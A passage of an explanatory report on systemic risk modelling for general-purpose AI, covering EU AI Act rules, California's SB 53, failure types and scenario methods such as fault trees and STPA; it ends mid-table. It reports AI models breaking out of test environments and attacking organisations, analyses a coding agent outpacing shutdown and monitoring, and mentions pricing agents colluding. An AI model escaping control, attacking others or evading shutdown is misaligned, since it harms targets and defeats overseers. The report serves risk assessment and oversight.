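# Systemic Risk Scenarios and Risk Modelling for General-Purpose AI

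## What systemic risk modelling is and what the rules require

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. GPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known families. A bank may use a model to answer customers, while a hospital uses the same one to summarise patient notes and a software firm uses it to write code. Each use of a model in a particular product, organisation or process is called a deployment. Systemic risk modelling means setting out, step by step, how such a model could lead to large-scale harm, so that people can judge how likely and how severe that harm would be.

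Risk modelling comes from older safety-critical industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which American nuclear analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results. This worked because engineers knew in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail. A general-purpose AI model operates in open-ended settings and can produce wrong answers that look right, so nobody can list its failures with the same confidence. As a result, the field has not yet agreed on how to do risk modelling for these models, although lawmakers already require it.

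### Risk, hazard and harm

Many risk analysts start from a definition by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two specialists in nuclear risk, in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). A statement of risk answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? One set of answers gives a scenario *s*, a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*. The risk is the collection of all such triplets:

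R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Keeping the triplets separate preserves information that is lost when they are combined into a single number. A one-in-ten chance of losing €1 million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing €1 billion have the same expected loss, €100,000, but a government would prepare for them quite differently. Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act defines risk more briefly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition omits the scenario, but the guidance on how to comply includes it.

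A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model that can write working attack code. The resulting harm might be a hospital losing its patient records for a week. A risk scenario describes the sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the harm: somebody gets access to the model, gets past its safeguards, finds a hospital with unpatched software and breaks in, and the hospital's staff then fail to restore the records from a backup. The chain of causal steps within a scenario is called a pathway. A high score on a hacking benchmark is evidence about the hazard, but not about the hospital's backups. A change at any step can alter the risk even if the model stays the same.

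Jackson and colleagues use "risk modelling" to mean both mapping the pathways from hazard to harm and quantifying them. In European guidance, "modelling" means only the mapping, and the quantifying is called "estimation". The narrower usage is more convenient because an analyst can map the pathways well and still have no good basis for the numbers.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

Under the AI Act, only the most capable models pose systemic risk. Article 3(65) sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security, to fundamental rights or to society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line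 of companies that build on the model and on one another's products. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations).

Finance and the study of complex systems use "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk that connected parts fail together or bring one another down. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces this meaning to research on banking crises. It cites a definition by Kaufman and Scott, which contrasts the breakdown of a whole system with the breakdown of its parts, and one by Schwarcz, which describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions. Neither definition depends on how advanced any single institution is.

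A risk can be systemic under Article 3(65) without being systemic in the network sense, where connected parts fail together, and the reverse is also true. For example, a frontier model could give a small group the help it lacked to make a biological weapon. This would take only one deployment, and no other product that uses the model would malfunction, yet European guidance lists this risk among those that providers must always assess. Conversely, several hundred lenders could screen applicants with a cheap model two generations behind the frontier, and a defect could make all of them turn away sound borrowers in the same month. Firms that counted on the credit would default, and their suppliers would suffer in turn. This failure would be systemic in the network sense, but it would fall outside Article 3(65) because the defect has nothing to do with frontier capabilities.

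Which risks count as systemic under the Act depends on the word "specific", for which Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. It could refer to categories of risk that exist only in the most advanced models, which would exclude nearly everything, since older models can also assist a cyberattack or spread disinformation. It could refer to the level of risk, so that a risk counts if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. Or it could cover any risk from a capability that advanced models have, even one that lesser models share, such as plain text generation. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open formulation but conclude that the second reading prevails, because it fits the rest of the Act and the Commission's guidelines.

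To apply the legal test, an analyst has to estimate how much more dangerous a model is than the less capable ones already in use. A risk that is high in absolute terms but roughly equal across old and new models does not qualify. Hacker and colleagues also point out the odd result that a model can lose its classification when newer models overtake it, even though its users, its defects and its place in the economy are unchanged.

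### Three kinds of link between deployments

In a common-cause failure, several deployments fail because of one thing they share. For example, a provider might release an update that makes its model misread dates, and a pharmacy, an airline and a court office that have no dealings with one another would all make scheduling errors the same morning.

In a cascade, a failure in one deployment causes failures in others. For example, a supplier's ordering system reports stock that does not exist, a manufacturer's planning system schedules production based on that report, and a haulier's system sends lorries to collect goods that were never made. This can happen even if the three systems run on unrelated models, because each system's output becomes the next one's input.

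Harm can also arise from interactions between components that each work properly. If two shops let AI agents set prices, each agent may respond sensibly to the other's last move, yet together they may keep pushing the price up. A tester who examined either agent alone would find nothing wrong.

Real events can combine all of these, and the first two are particularly easy to confuse, because both leave a record of systems going down at about the same time. A small calculation shows how misleading that record can be. Suppose two deployments, A and B, use a model with a fault that appears on 1 per cent of days. On those days each deployment fails with probability 0.9, independently of the other. On all other days each fails with probability 0.001. Then:

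P(A fails) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01

P(A and B both fail) = 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0081

P(B fails, given that A has failed) ≈ 0.0081 / 0.01 ≈ 0.81

Anyone who sees A fail should raise the probability that B has failed from 1 per cent to 81 per cent, even though A has no effect on B. If an engineer switched A off on a day picked at random, B's chance of failing would stay at 1 per cent. A common cause can therefore produce correlated failures without a cascade. To show a cascade, an analyst needs evidence of a channel through which A's output or absence reaches B, and some reason to think that B would have kept working if that channel had been closed.

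The existence of a channel between systems does not show that a failure will spread through it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses this point for infrastructure, where electricity supports communications, and communications support logistics and emergency services. Network research has shown that failures can cascade through such dependencies in specified mathematical models. Applying that result to an actual power grid or hospital requires evidence about its dependencies and about the spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures that might stop the spread. Feedback between systems can dampen a disturbance as well as amplify it.

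The right remedy depends on this distinction. Moving half the deployments to a different model limits a common-cause failure but does little against a cascade if the systems still trust one another's outputs. Cutting the connection between A and B in the example above would achieve nothing. Backups need the same scrutiny because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, protective arrangements that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or information. For example, a fallback assistant may fail along with the main one if both run on the same model.

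### The EU Code of Practice, measure by measure

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but gives little detail about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations in some other way. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the main incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as a sign of compliance with the Act. However, under the objectives stated at the start of the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

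The chairs and vice-chairs of the relevant chapter assumed when drafting it that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

**Measure 2.1: identifying the risks.** A provider arrives at its list of systemic risks by two routes. Four "specified" risks go on the list automatically:

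- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

The provider identifies any other systemic risks itself. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on incident data and information about similar models. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk using the Code's appendices, and decides which risks are systemic under the Act's definition.

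Measure 2.2 is a single sentence requiring signatories to develop, for each identified risk, "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail". It does not set a minimum number of scenarios, a template or a starting point. The glossary is of limited help. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment, and a systemic risk scenario as a scenario in which a systemic risk might materialise. Providers may use any of many techniques to build scenarios, from fault trees to structured brainstorming, but they do not have to.

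When a provider tests a model, its testers must be at least as skilled as the malicious users in the relevant scenario. A provider can also skip parts of the procedure by showing that a new model is as safe as an earlier one, provided, among other conditions, that it foresees no materially different scenario. A thin set of scenarios therefore makes the tests easier to pass and the exemption easier to claim.

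Measure 3.3 covers systemic risk modelling, which the glossary describes as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, build on their scenarios and take account of the information they have gathered. The measure lists no methods, even as examples, although the neighbouring measures list many. Measure 3.1, on background information, includes literature reviews, incident databases and expert panels. Measure 3.2, on testing, includes benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps human users.

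The definition of "state of the art" does not fill the gap. The glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice is what providers themselves accept as best. Jackson and colleagues brought 22 experts together to discuss the question and found no consensus on what the forefront is. In practice, the provider chooses a method and has to defend that choice. Under Measure 10.1, it records its reasons and gives them on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

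Under **Measure 3.4**, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The methods must again be state of the art, but the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" probability with "high" impact, and a percentage range for probability paired with a range of damage in euros.

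A provider can therefore comply without giving any numbers. There is a fair case for allowing this, since a made-up percentage is worse than an honest description in words. But two providers may both report a "moderate" risk and mean probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, and readers could not tell. Readers also cannot add verbal ratings together to estimate a total risk.

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to determine whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, using criteria written beforehand. For the four specified risks, the criteria are tiers, which must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one tier the model has not reached. Tiers may also incorporate risk estimates. Signatories must take their risk analysis into account and leave a safety margin for error, and Measure 4.2 allows them to proceed only if the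 risks are acceptable. They choose the acceptable level themselves. CSET sees the main value of this arrangement in setting the criteria in advance, so that a company cannot quietly loosen them just before a release.

Together, these rules mean that a provider can base most of the decision on capability. It may map pathways under Measure 3.3 and add estimates to them under Measure 3.4, then set a tier defined only by a test score. The Code does not specify how closely the score must follow from the pathways.

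### Where interactions and common failures enter the Code

The Code addresses connected systems in Appendix 1.2, which lists characteristics that help a provider decide whether a risk is systemic. One is "compounding or cascading", which applies when a risk "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". This is a contributing characteristic. The essential ones repeat the conditions of Article 3(65), and a risk can meet all of them without any chain reaction.

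Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk. The behavioural tendencies it lists include "colluding" with other AI systems and mis-coordination or conflict with them. Its contextual factors include interactions with other AI models or systems and the number of businesses and end-users that rely on the model. According to the recitals, an assessment of the model should also include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the other software into which companies may integrate it.

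Providers use all of this to identify risks. Once a provider has identified a risk, Measures 3.3 and 3.4 apply to it in the same general terms as to any other. Providers have no separate duty to model deployments jointly or to estimate the chance that many fail at once.

The failure of many deployments through one shared fault is not among the four specified risks, so it reaches the list only if the provider identifies it through its own search. The Code's examples of what to look for include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure and economic security, and it lists "lack of performance reliability" as a source of risk. The risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. An ordinary defect that older models share would probably fail that test under the reading that Hacker and colleagues consider correct. Large-scale discrimination and false output also reach the list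 only through the provider's own search, and Hacker and colleagues are uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will consider these risks in practice.

The best counterargument is that companies hand over important work because of frontier capabilities, so a shared fault in a frontier model does more damage than the same fault in a weaker one. On that view, the risk qualifies as systemic because it is higher at the frontier. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a provider being willing to make it.

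### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It contains what the European rules lack, a numerical threshold for harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

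- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the statute sets a minimum consequence and outlines the permitted scenarios, but specifies no probability beyond "foreseeable and material". Jackson and colleagues note that the statute, like the Code, leaves the choice of method open.

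SB 53 covers failures across many deployments more narrowly than the Code does. If a faulty update cost each of 10,000 businesses $200,000, the total would be $2 billion, twice SB 53's threshold. Lawyers could dispute whether that was one incident or 10,000, but the loss would fall outside SB 53's definition either way, because a model that simply gives wrong answers has done none of the things the definition lists. The Code leaves a provider free to identify this risk and include it. A cyberattack that a model launched by itself and that spread from company to company would fit SB 53's definition much better.

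### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A separate EU proposal to postpone obligations for high-risk AI systems does not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited in the same article, judged the AI Office's projected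 staff and budget inadequate for its work.

Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a Commission official on keeping up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In July 2026, before the powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic has said that Claude also reached the internet during testing that summer and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, a step that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as an investigation.

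*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission had only requested information from the two companies and was still assessing their replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, according to people Bloomberg interviewed.

One obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Risk assessment would then be central to the first case under these rules, but a case about agents that escaped from test environments may well end without a ruling on which modelling methods count as state of the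 art.

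## Choosing and building the scenarios

Providers choose their own scenarios under Measure 2.2 of the Code. Analysts map pathways and estimate probabilities only for those scenarios, so the final figure omits any risk the scenarios do not cover, even a large one.

### Deciding the scope

An analyst has to decide which harm to measure, and in what unit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in US dollars. With a single unit, an analyst can compare a theft from a bank with a shutdown at a factory. But if an attack closes a hospital's emergency department, a risk model in dollars will include the ransom and the lost income but not the patients who died on the way to another hospital. An analyst who cares about both the financial losses and the deaths has to count them separately.

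An amount of harm also needs a time period. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating the tolerable risk as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance of losing a given sum in a year. Where severity is hard to measure, it accepts a description of the event with a numerical limit on its probability, such as at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The period matters because a 10 per cent chance each year, independent of the years before, comes to 41 per cent over five years.

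The analyst must also say whether the scenario covers the model alone or also the system built around it. Jackson and colleagues favour the whole system, including its tools, its interface and the software that lets the model act. A model that only produces text cannot delete a database unless the system around it gives it access, such as an administrator's password. The Code's duties apply to the model, so a provider has to state which surrounding systems it assumes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists circumstances to consider, including access to tools, lack of oversight, interactions with other AI systems and the number of users. For failures across many deployments, the number of users can matter the most of these, because small losses add up.

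*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) has assessors write such choices down at the start. They record the time frame, the version of the system, their access to it and whether the assessment also covers future versions. They also record assumptions, such as that the system has no direct internet access. If the provider later connects it to the internet, anyone with the record can see which scenarios need redoing.

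*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) lists what a well-formed scenario contains: the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may succeed or fail, and the final harm. "Hackers use AI to attack hospitals" is incomplete because it names a hazard and hints at a harm but includes no intermediate steps that anyone could estimate or prevent.

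### Crossing actors, targets and attack types

Murray and colleagues generate scenarios by combining lists of actors, targets and attack types. The actors come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. The targets are sectors that American and British agencies class as critical infrastructure, such as finance, healthcare and transport. The attack types come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Together the lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model one by one.

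Murray and colleagues next drop unrealistic combinations (hobbyists, for example, rarely attack well-guarded defence systems) and favour those that have happened often and are typical of the actor, adding a few novel ones for variety. They also check that the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI helps attackers. AI can make a given attack more likely to work, let the same people attempt many more attacks, and enable attacks that nobody could carry out before. Cybersecurity experts then review the selection.

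An outsider can follow this procedure and object to a particular omission, which is an advantage over a list drawn up without a method. But the grid covers only attacks. A faulty update that makes thousands of products fail has no actor or attack type, so it would not be among the 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues also do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption.

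### Searching from the properties of the system

Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system instead of the attacker. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the Reactor Safety Study. Their assessors work through four categories:

- capabilities, meaning what the system can do, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as what it knows about biology or software flaws
- affordances, meaning what it can reach or use, such as the internet
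- impact domains, meaning where the harm would fall, such as individuals, public institutions or ecosystems

Each category divides into narrower entries, down to individual hazards. An assessor imagines each entry at its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed and works out what new harm becomes possible. Assessors can also examine entries in pairs, because some are more dangerous together. For example, knowledge of software flaws is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network. Assessors look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted, and from incompetence, where it fails at something people relied on. The faulty update that the attacker grid does not cover is an example of incompetence.

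Assessors then trace each pathway in both directions. A forward trace might run from advanced reasoning to an exploited software flaw, then to disrupted infrastructure and finally to harm to society. A backward trace might start with mass manipulation, which would require detailed models of human psychology, and those would require reasoning ability and knowledge of human behaviour. If a backward trace ends at a capability from which no forward trace started, the assessor has found a gap.

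For the steps in between, the framework includes a catalogue of ways harm can spread and grow. In one example, an AI system makes slightly biased diagnoses, and the small harms add up as doctors use it more. Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, which disadvantage the same patients, and medical practice gradually adapts to the system. This example is closer to a common-cause failure than anything in the attacker grid. The catalogue only names the mechanisms, so assessors mostly have to rely on structured expert judgement to estimate their strength.

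Assessors give each scenario a severity level and a likelihood level, each a broad band. Severity level 1 starts at one death or $10 million in damage, level 2 at 20 deaths or $200 million, level 3 at 700 deaths or $7 billion, and level 6, the highest, at 500 million deaths. Both of SB 53's thresholds, 50 deaths and $1 billion, fall within level 2. Likelihood runs from level 0, for the practically impossible, to level 8, for a chance of one in ten or more within the time frame. Most steps between levels are a factor of ten.

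A standard table converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. A harm of severity 3 with a chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100 gets a 5. So does a harm of severity 5 (at least 3.5 million deaths) with a chance between one in a million and one in 100,000. Readers who see only the 5 cannot tell these cases apart, as they could with Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, so they also need the underlying records.

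A report card shows the highest risk level found in each part of the assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the highest level rather than the average so that mild scenarios would not mask a severe one. However, fifty separate scenarios at level 5 produce the same mark as one, so readers can learn little from the card about total risk. A second output counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, and a log records the reasoning behind them.

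### Looking for unsafe control actions

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how accidents could arise from the way people and machines direct one another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Next they identify when each instruction would be unsafe, and finally they work out how those unsafe instructions could occur. Under the checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), an instruction can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed or out of order, or because it lasts too long or is cut short.

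In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a frontier AI company. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents. In their diagram, a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. The safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent, but this instruction is unsafe if it comes after the agent has already produced something dangerous.

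They give two ways this could happen. The team may see the need to act but have to wait for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the team. In both cases the warning is correct, the team makes the right decision and the shutdown command works, but the agent acts faster than the procedure for stopping it.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees and event trees, the classic diagrams of nuclear safety, because these trace harm to parts that fail and assume a clear triggering event. The criticism is slightly overstated, since an analyst can write "warning arrives after the damage" into a fault tree. But an analyst who works down a list of components and asks how each might break is unlikely to think of it.

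They also used a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to look for ways ordinary work could weaken good safeguards. When a company upgrades its agent, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly while the monitoring is still tuned to the old version. A slower problem is that tests, documentation and reviewers' expectations increasingly reflect the agent's earlier code as it accumulates, so a systematic bias in that code can end up in the tests that should catch it.

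These findings are candidates for further checking. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and declined to rank the hazards because a ranking based on public documents would look better grounded than it was. They expect other analysts with the same sources would draw a different diagram and find different hazards. A language model suggested many of their candidate scenarios, which may also have skewed the selection.

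STPA also has a gap when applied to a network of deployments. Barrett and colleagues used a simple control structure and had not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents or no single controller. Thousands of firms building on one model come close to having no controller. The provider can withdraw an update, but nobody directs how all the firms use the model.

### Fault trees and event trees for one shared flaw

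Suppose many software firms use the same coding assistant, and it starts writing code that doesn't check whether logged-in customers are opening their own records. Anyone who changes the customer number in a web address can then read another customer's invoices. The harm to analyse is criminals copying customer records from hundreds of firms in the same month.

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with this harm and works backward, asking at each point what must have happened first. Here the harm requires all three of the main entries:

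- Hundreds of firms sell products without the check, which in turn requires both of these:
  - The assistant omits the check for many firms at once, because of its training data, a recent update or a faulty public example that it copies.
  - The firms' safeguards miss the omission: the programmer accepts the code, the tests pass and the security scan finds nothing.
- Criminals discover the flaw and realise that many products share it.
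- The firms do not repair their products in time, either because nobody warns them or because the repair takes too long.

An analyst can use the finished tree to identify the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. Touzet and colleagues recommend using them to decide what to quantify first. Here they also help to show that the tests may offer less protection than they seem to. If the assistant wrote the tests too, one defect can cause both the omission and the failure of the tests. An analyst who treats the two as separate events will count the tests as an extra layer of defence at every firm, including those where the assistant wrote them.

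In an event tree, the analyst instead starts from a trigger, here an update that makes the assistant omit the check, and follows the consequences as each safeguard succeeds or fails.

| Does the provider withdraw the update within a day? | Do most firms' own checks catch the flaw? | Do honest researchers find it before criminals do? | Do firms repair their products in time? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
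| Yes | – | – | – | Firms correct one day's code |
| No | Yes | – | – | Only the few firms that missed the flaw are exposed |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Hundreds of firms pay for urgent repairs, but lose no records |
| No | No | Yes | No | Slower firms lose customer records |
| No | No | No | – | Criminals copy records from hundreds of firms |

The fault tree covers only one harm, so it leaves out the milder endings that the event tree includes. But it does include causes other than the update, such as bad training data. For this reason, as Campos and colleagues point out, analysts in nuclear power and aviation combine the two. A bow-tie diagram puts the fault tree's causes to the left of a central event and the event tree's consequences to the right.

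Neither tree handles the number of firms well. An event tree usually splits into yes and no, and "most firms" could leave 60 firms exposed or 6,000. The analyst can add branches for different numbers but can't use the tree to work out how likely each number is. Those likelihoods depend on what the firms share besides the assistant, such as a scanning tool or review habits.

Touzet and colleagues also review techniques that are useful at other stages. In a preliminary hazard analysis, people go through checklists early in a design to find the main areas of concern. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they take one component at a time and ask how it could fail and what would follow. For the coding assistant, they might examine the provider's update process and list failures such as a missed test, a wrong version and a withdrawal that reaches only some customers. The partial withdrawal would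 add a branch to the event tree above.

### Stories about possible futures

Foresight narratives are a looser kind of scenario, in which a writer describes how the world might develop over several years without estimating how probable that is. According to Jackson and colleagues, the literature on catastrophic AI risk offers increasingly sophisticated scenarios but few methods for assigning them probabilities. Writers usually express uncertainty by telling more than one story. A regulator therefore cannot easily use these stories to set a risk threshold or choose between two safeguards.

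They help analysts question the assumptions behind the causal scenarios. For example, a story might be set in 2030, when most small firms no longer employ programmers and rely on one assistant for repairs as well as new code. Even without an estimate of its likelihood, this story undermines the table above, which assumes that firms repair their products independently of the assistant that caused the flaw. An analyst can then add that dependency to the tree and look for evidence of how many firms already work this way.

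A story misleads readers who treat its vividness as evidence. Added detail often makes a story more convincing, but each detail can only make the whole story less probable. An analyst using a story in a risk estimate should reduce it to the few events that the harm requires.

Scenarios are also worse when they are built around whatever numbers are available. Touzet and colleagues complain that existing work tends to quantify what people can already measure, chiefly model capabilities, rather than the steps that a causal scenario would show to be important. In the coding case, a benchmark score for the assistant would be easy to obtain, but the time firms take to install a repair could matter more.

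### Common errors and their symptoms

Analysts who rely on precedent tend to miss new kinds of event. RAND's scale of attackers, for example, has no category for a model that attacks others while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The clearest sign of this mistake is an incident or test result that fits none of the analysts' scenarios.

Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of risks, to find such cases before an accident reveals them. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. A user can supply dangerous biological knowledge in those documents, even if the provider has filtered it out of the training data. If an analyst had assumed that this knowledge comes only from training, the risk model would need revising.

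The steps in a scenario can be too broad or too narrow. Murray and colleagues explain that an expert asked about one very broad step has to weigh several factors at once, which makes the answer less accurate. With very narrow steps, the analyst has to pick a specific route and will overlook others that an expert might have included in a broad estimate. Experts may also picture different mechanisms at each step, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen.

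When a step is too broad, experts often disagree widely because they are answering different questions. The analyst can detect steps that are too narrow by combining their probabilities and comparing the result with records of real attacks. If an attack has ten required steps and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If records show that half of such attacks succeed, the analyst has probably left out alternative routes or counted the same obstacle twice.

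Murray and colleagues use several rules to avoid dividing an attack into too few or too many steps. They split a step until an expert can estimate each part and every way AI affects it is visible. They leave out anything the attack doesn't require and anything that repeats an earlier obstacle. They stop splitting when there is data on how a step turns out but not on how it happens. They also avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. This last rule keeps the calculation manageable, but it suits cascades poorly, because the next failure in a cascade depends on which system failed before.

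Poor coverage is the hardest error to detect. The experts convened by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. There is no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have good catalogues of attacks. A lower bound can still help identify the main pathways or compare two safeguards, but it cannot show that total risk is below a limit. The result is also a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high.

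One easy way to check for missing scenarios is to have two teams build their sets separately. If each team produces 20 scenarios and only five appear in both sets, both teams have probably missed many. A large overlap is weaker evidence that the sets are complete, because the teams may have read the same literature.

### An objection from nuclear practice

Critics object that risk methods from the nuclear industry need a list of possible failures, which nobody has for AI. Engineers can't divide a neural network into components and combine their failure rates, as they can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues take this difficulty seriously, and compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

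They reply that analysts can adapt the method to what they know, using broad bands instead of exact probabilities and a structured search instead of a complete list of failures. A written record of assumptions lets others challenge the result. They argue that a defensible estimate to within a factor of ten is more useful than saying only that a disaster is plausible, and that waiting for hard evidence is also risky. They concede that the method cannot fully deal with unknown failures and that two teams may reach different figures. Their workbook was also still in an early test version, and studies of whether it helps assessors find more hazards had not yet been done.

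Carlucci and colleagues, by contrast, look for loss-of-control hazards without quantifying the risk. They see no established way to divide the pathway into steps, no catastrophic precedent from which to estimate a rate, and no mature tests of a model's propensity to cause such harm. The two groups agree on how poor the evidence is but disagree about whether a rough estimate with stated reasons helps or misleads decision-makers.

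Broad bands are a reasonable way to handle scarce data, but nobody can assign a band to a failure they have not thought of. Working backward from the harm helps more with such failures. A hospital knows that losing its patient records for a week would endanger patients, whether a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent deletes them. A tested backup that none of them can reach helps in all three cases, and also when the cause is one that nobody has listed. An incomplete set of scenarios can therefore justify buying the backup, but not claiming that the hospital has less than a 1 per cent chance of losing its records.

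## Mapping what deployments share and how they affect one another

The number of organisations that one flaw can affect depends on what they share, and no organisation can see this from its own contracts. A hospital knows which company sold it a note-taking assistant, but it may not know which model the assistant runs on. It doesn't know that the local benefits office has bought a different product that runs on the same model. An analyst has to combine records from many organisations to find such links.

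### Taking the inventory

The analyst starts by listing the deployments, with a separate entry for each use, because two uses within one organisation may depend on different things. Each entry records:

- the model, its exact version, and whether new versions arrive automatically
- the company that provides the model, and the cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) where it runs
- the tools the model can use and the data it reads
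- the payment and login services it needs
- where its output goes
- who takes over if it stops, and how much of the work they could do

Vendors have to supply many of these answers, and some will have to ask their own suppliers. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, advises organisations to map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers (reported in Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). If a vendor refuses to answer, the analyst should write "unknown", because other people may read a blank as "none".

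The analyst then joins the entries into a graph, a diagram of points and lines. Each deployment is a point, as is each component that a deployment needs, such as a model or a cloud region. A plain line joins a component to each deployment that needs it. An arrow runs from one deployment to another that uses its output. A component with many plain lines is a possible source of common-cause failure, and a failure could cascade along a chain of arrows.

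### Six deployments and four vendors

Suppose an analyst collects records for six deployments in one region. All the details here are invented.

| Deployment | Vendor | Model | Cloud region | Login service | Uses output from | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A: writes discharge summaries | Vendor 1 | M, newest version | North | L | Hospital B | Doctors write them |
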